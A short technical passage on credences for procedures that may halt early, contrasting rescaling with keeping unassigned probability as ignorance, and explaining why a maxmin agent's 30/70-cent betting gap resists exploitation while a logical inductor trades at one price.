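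Appel considered rescaling the credences when a procedure can halt early, which would remove a similar shortfall. If the procedure draws S first with probability 0.3, draws not-S first with probability 0.3, and halts before drawing either with probability 0.4, rescaling raises both credences from 0.3 to 0.5. Appel later reported that a program could still approximate the rescaled credences in a known time, though with very loose bounds. Wyeth and Hutter's agent instead keeps the missing 0.4 as ignorance.

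The maxmin agent can keep buying at 30 cents and selling at 70 cents indefinitely, because traders can't profit from either side of the gap. A trader who buys a pair of $1 bets from her, one on a claim and one on its negation, pays $1.40 for something worth $1. A trader who sells her the pair receives 60 cents and owes $1. A logical inductor has to buy and sell at the same price, so the same trades that make its beliefs coherent also remove this kind of caution.
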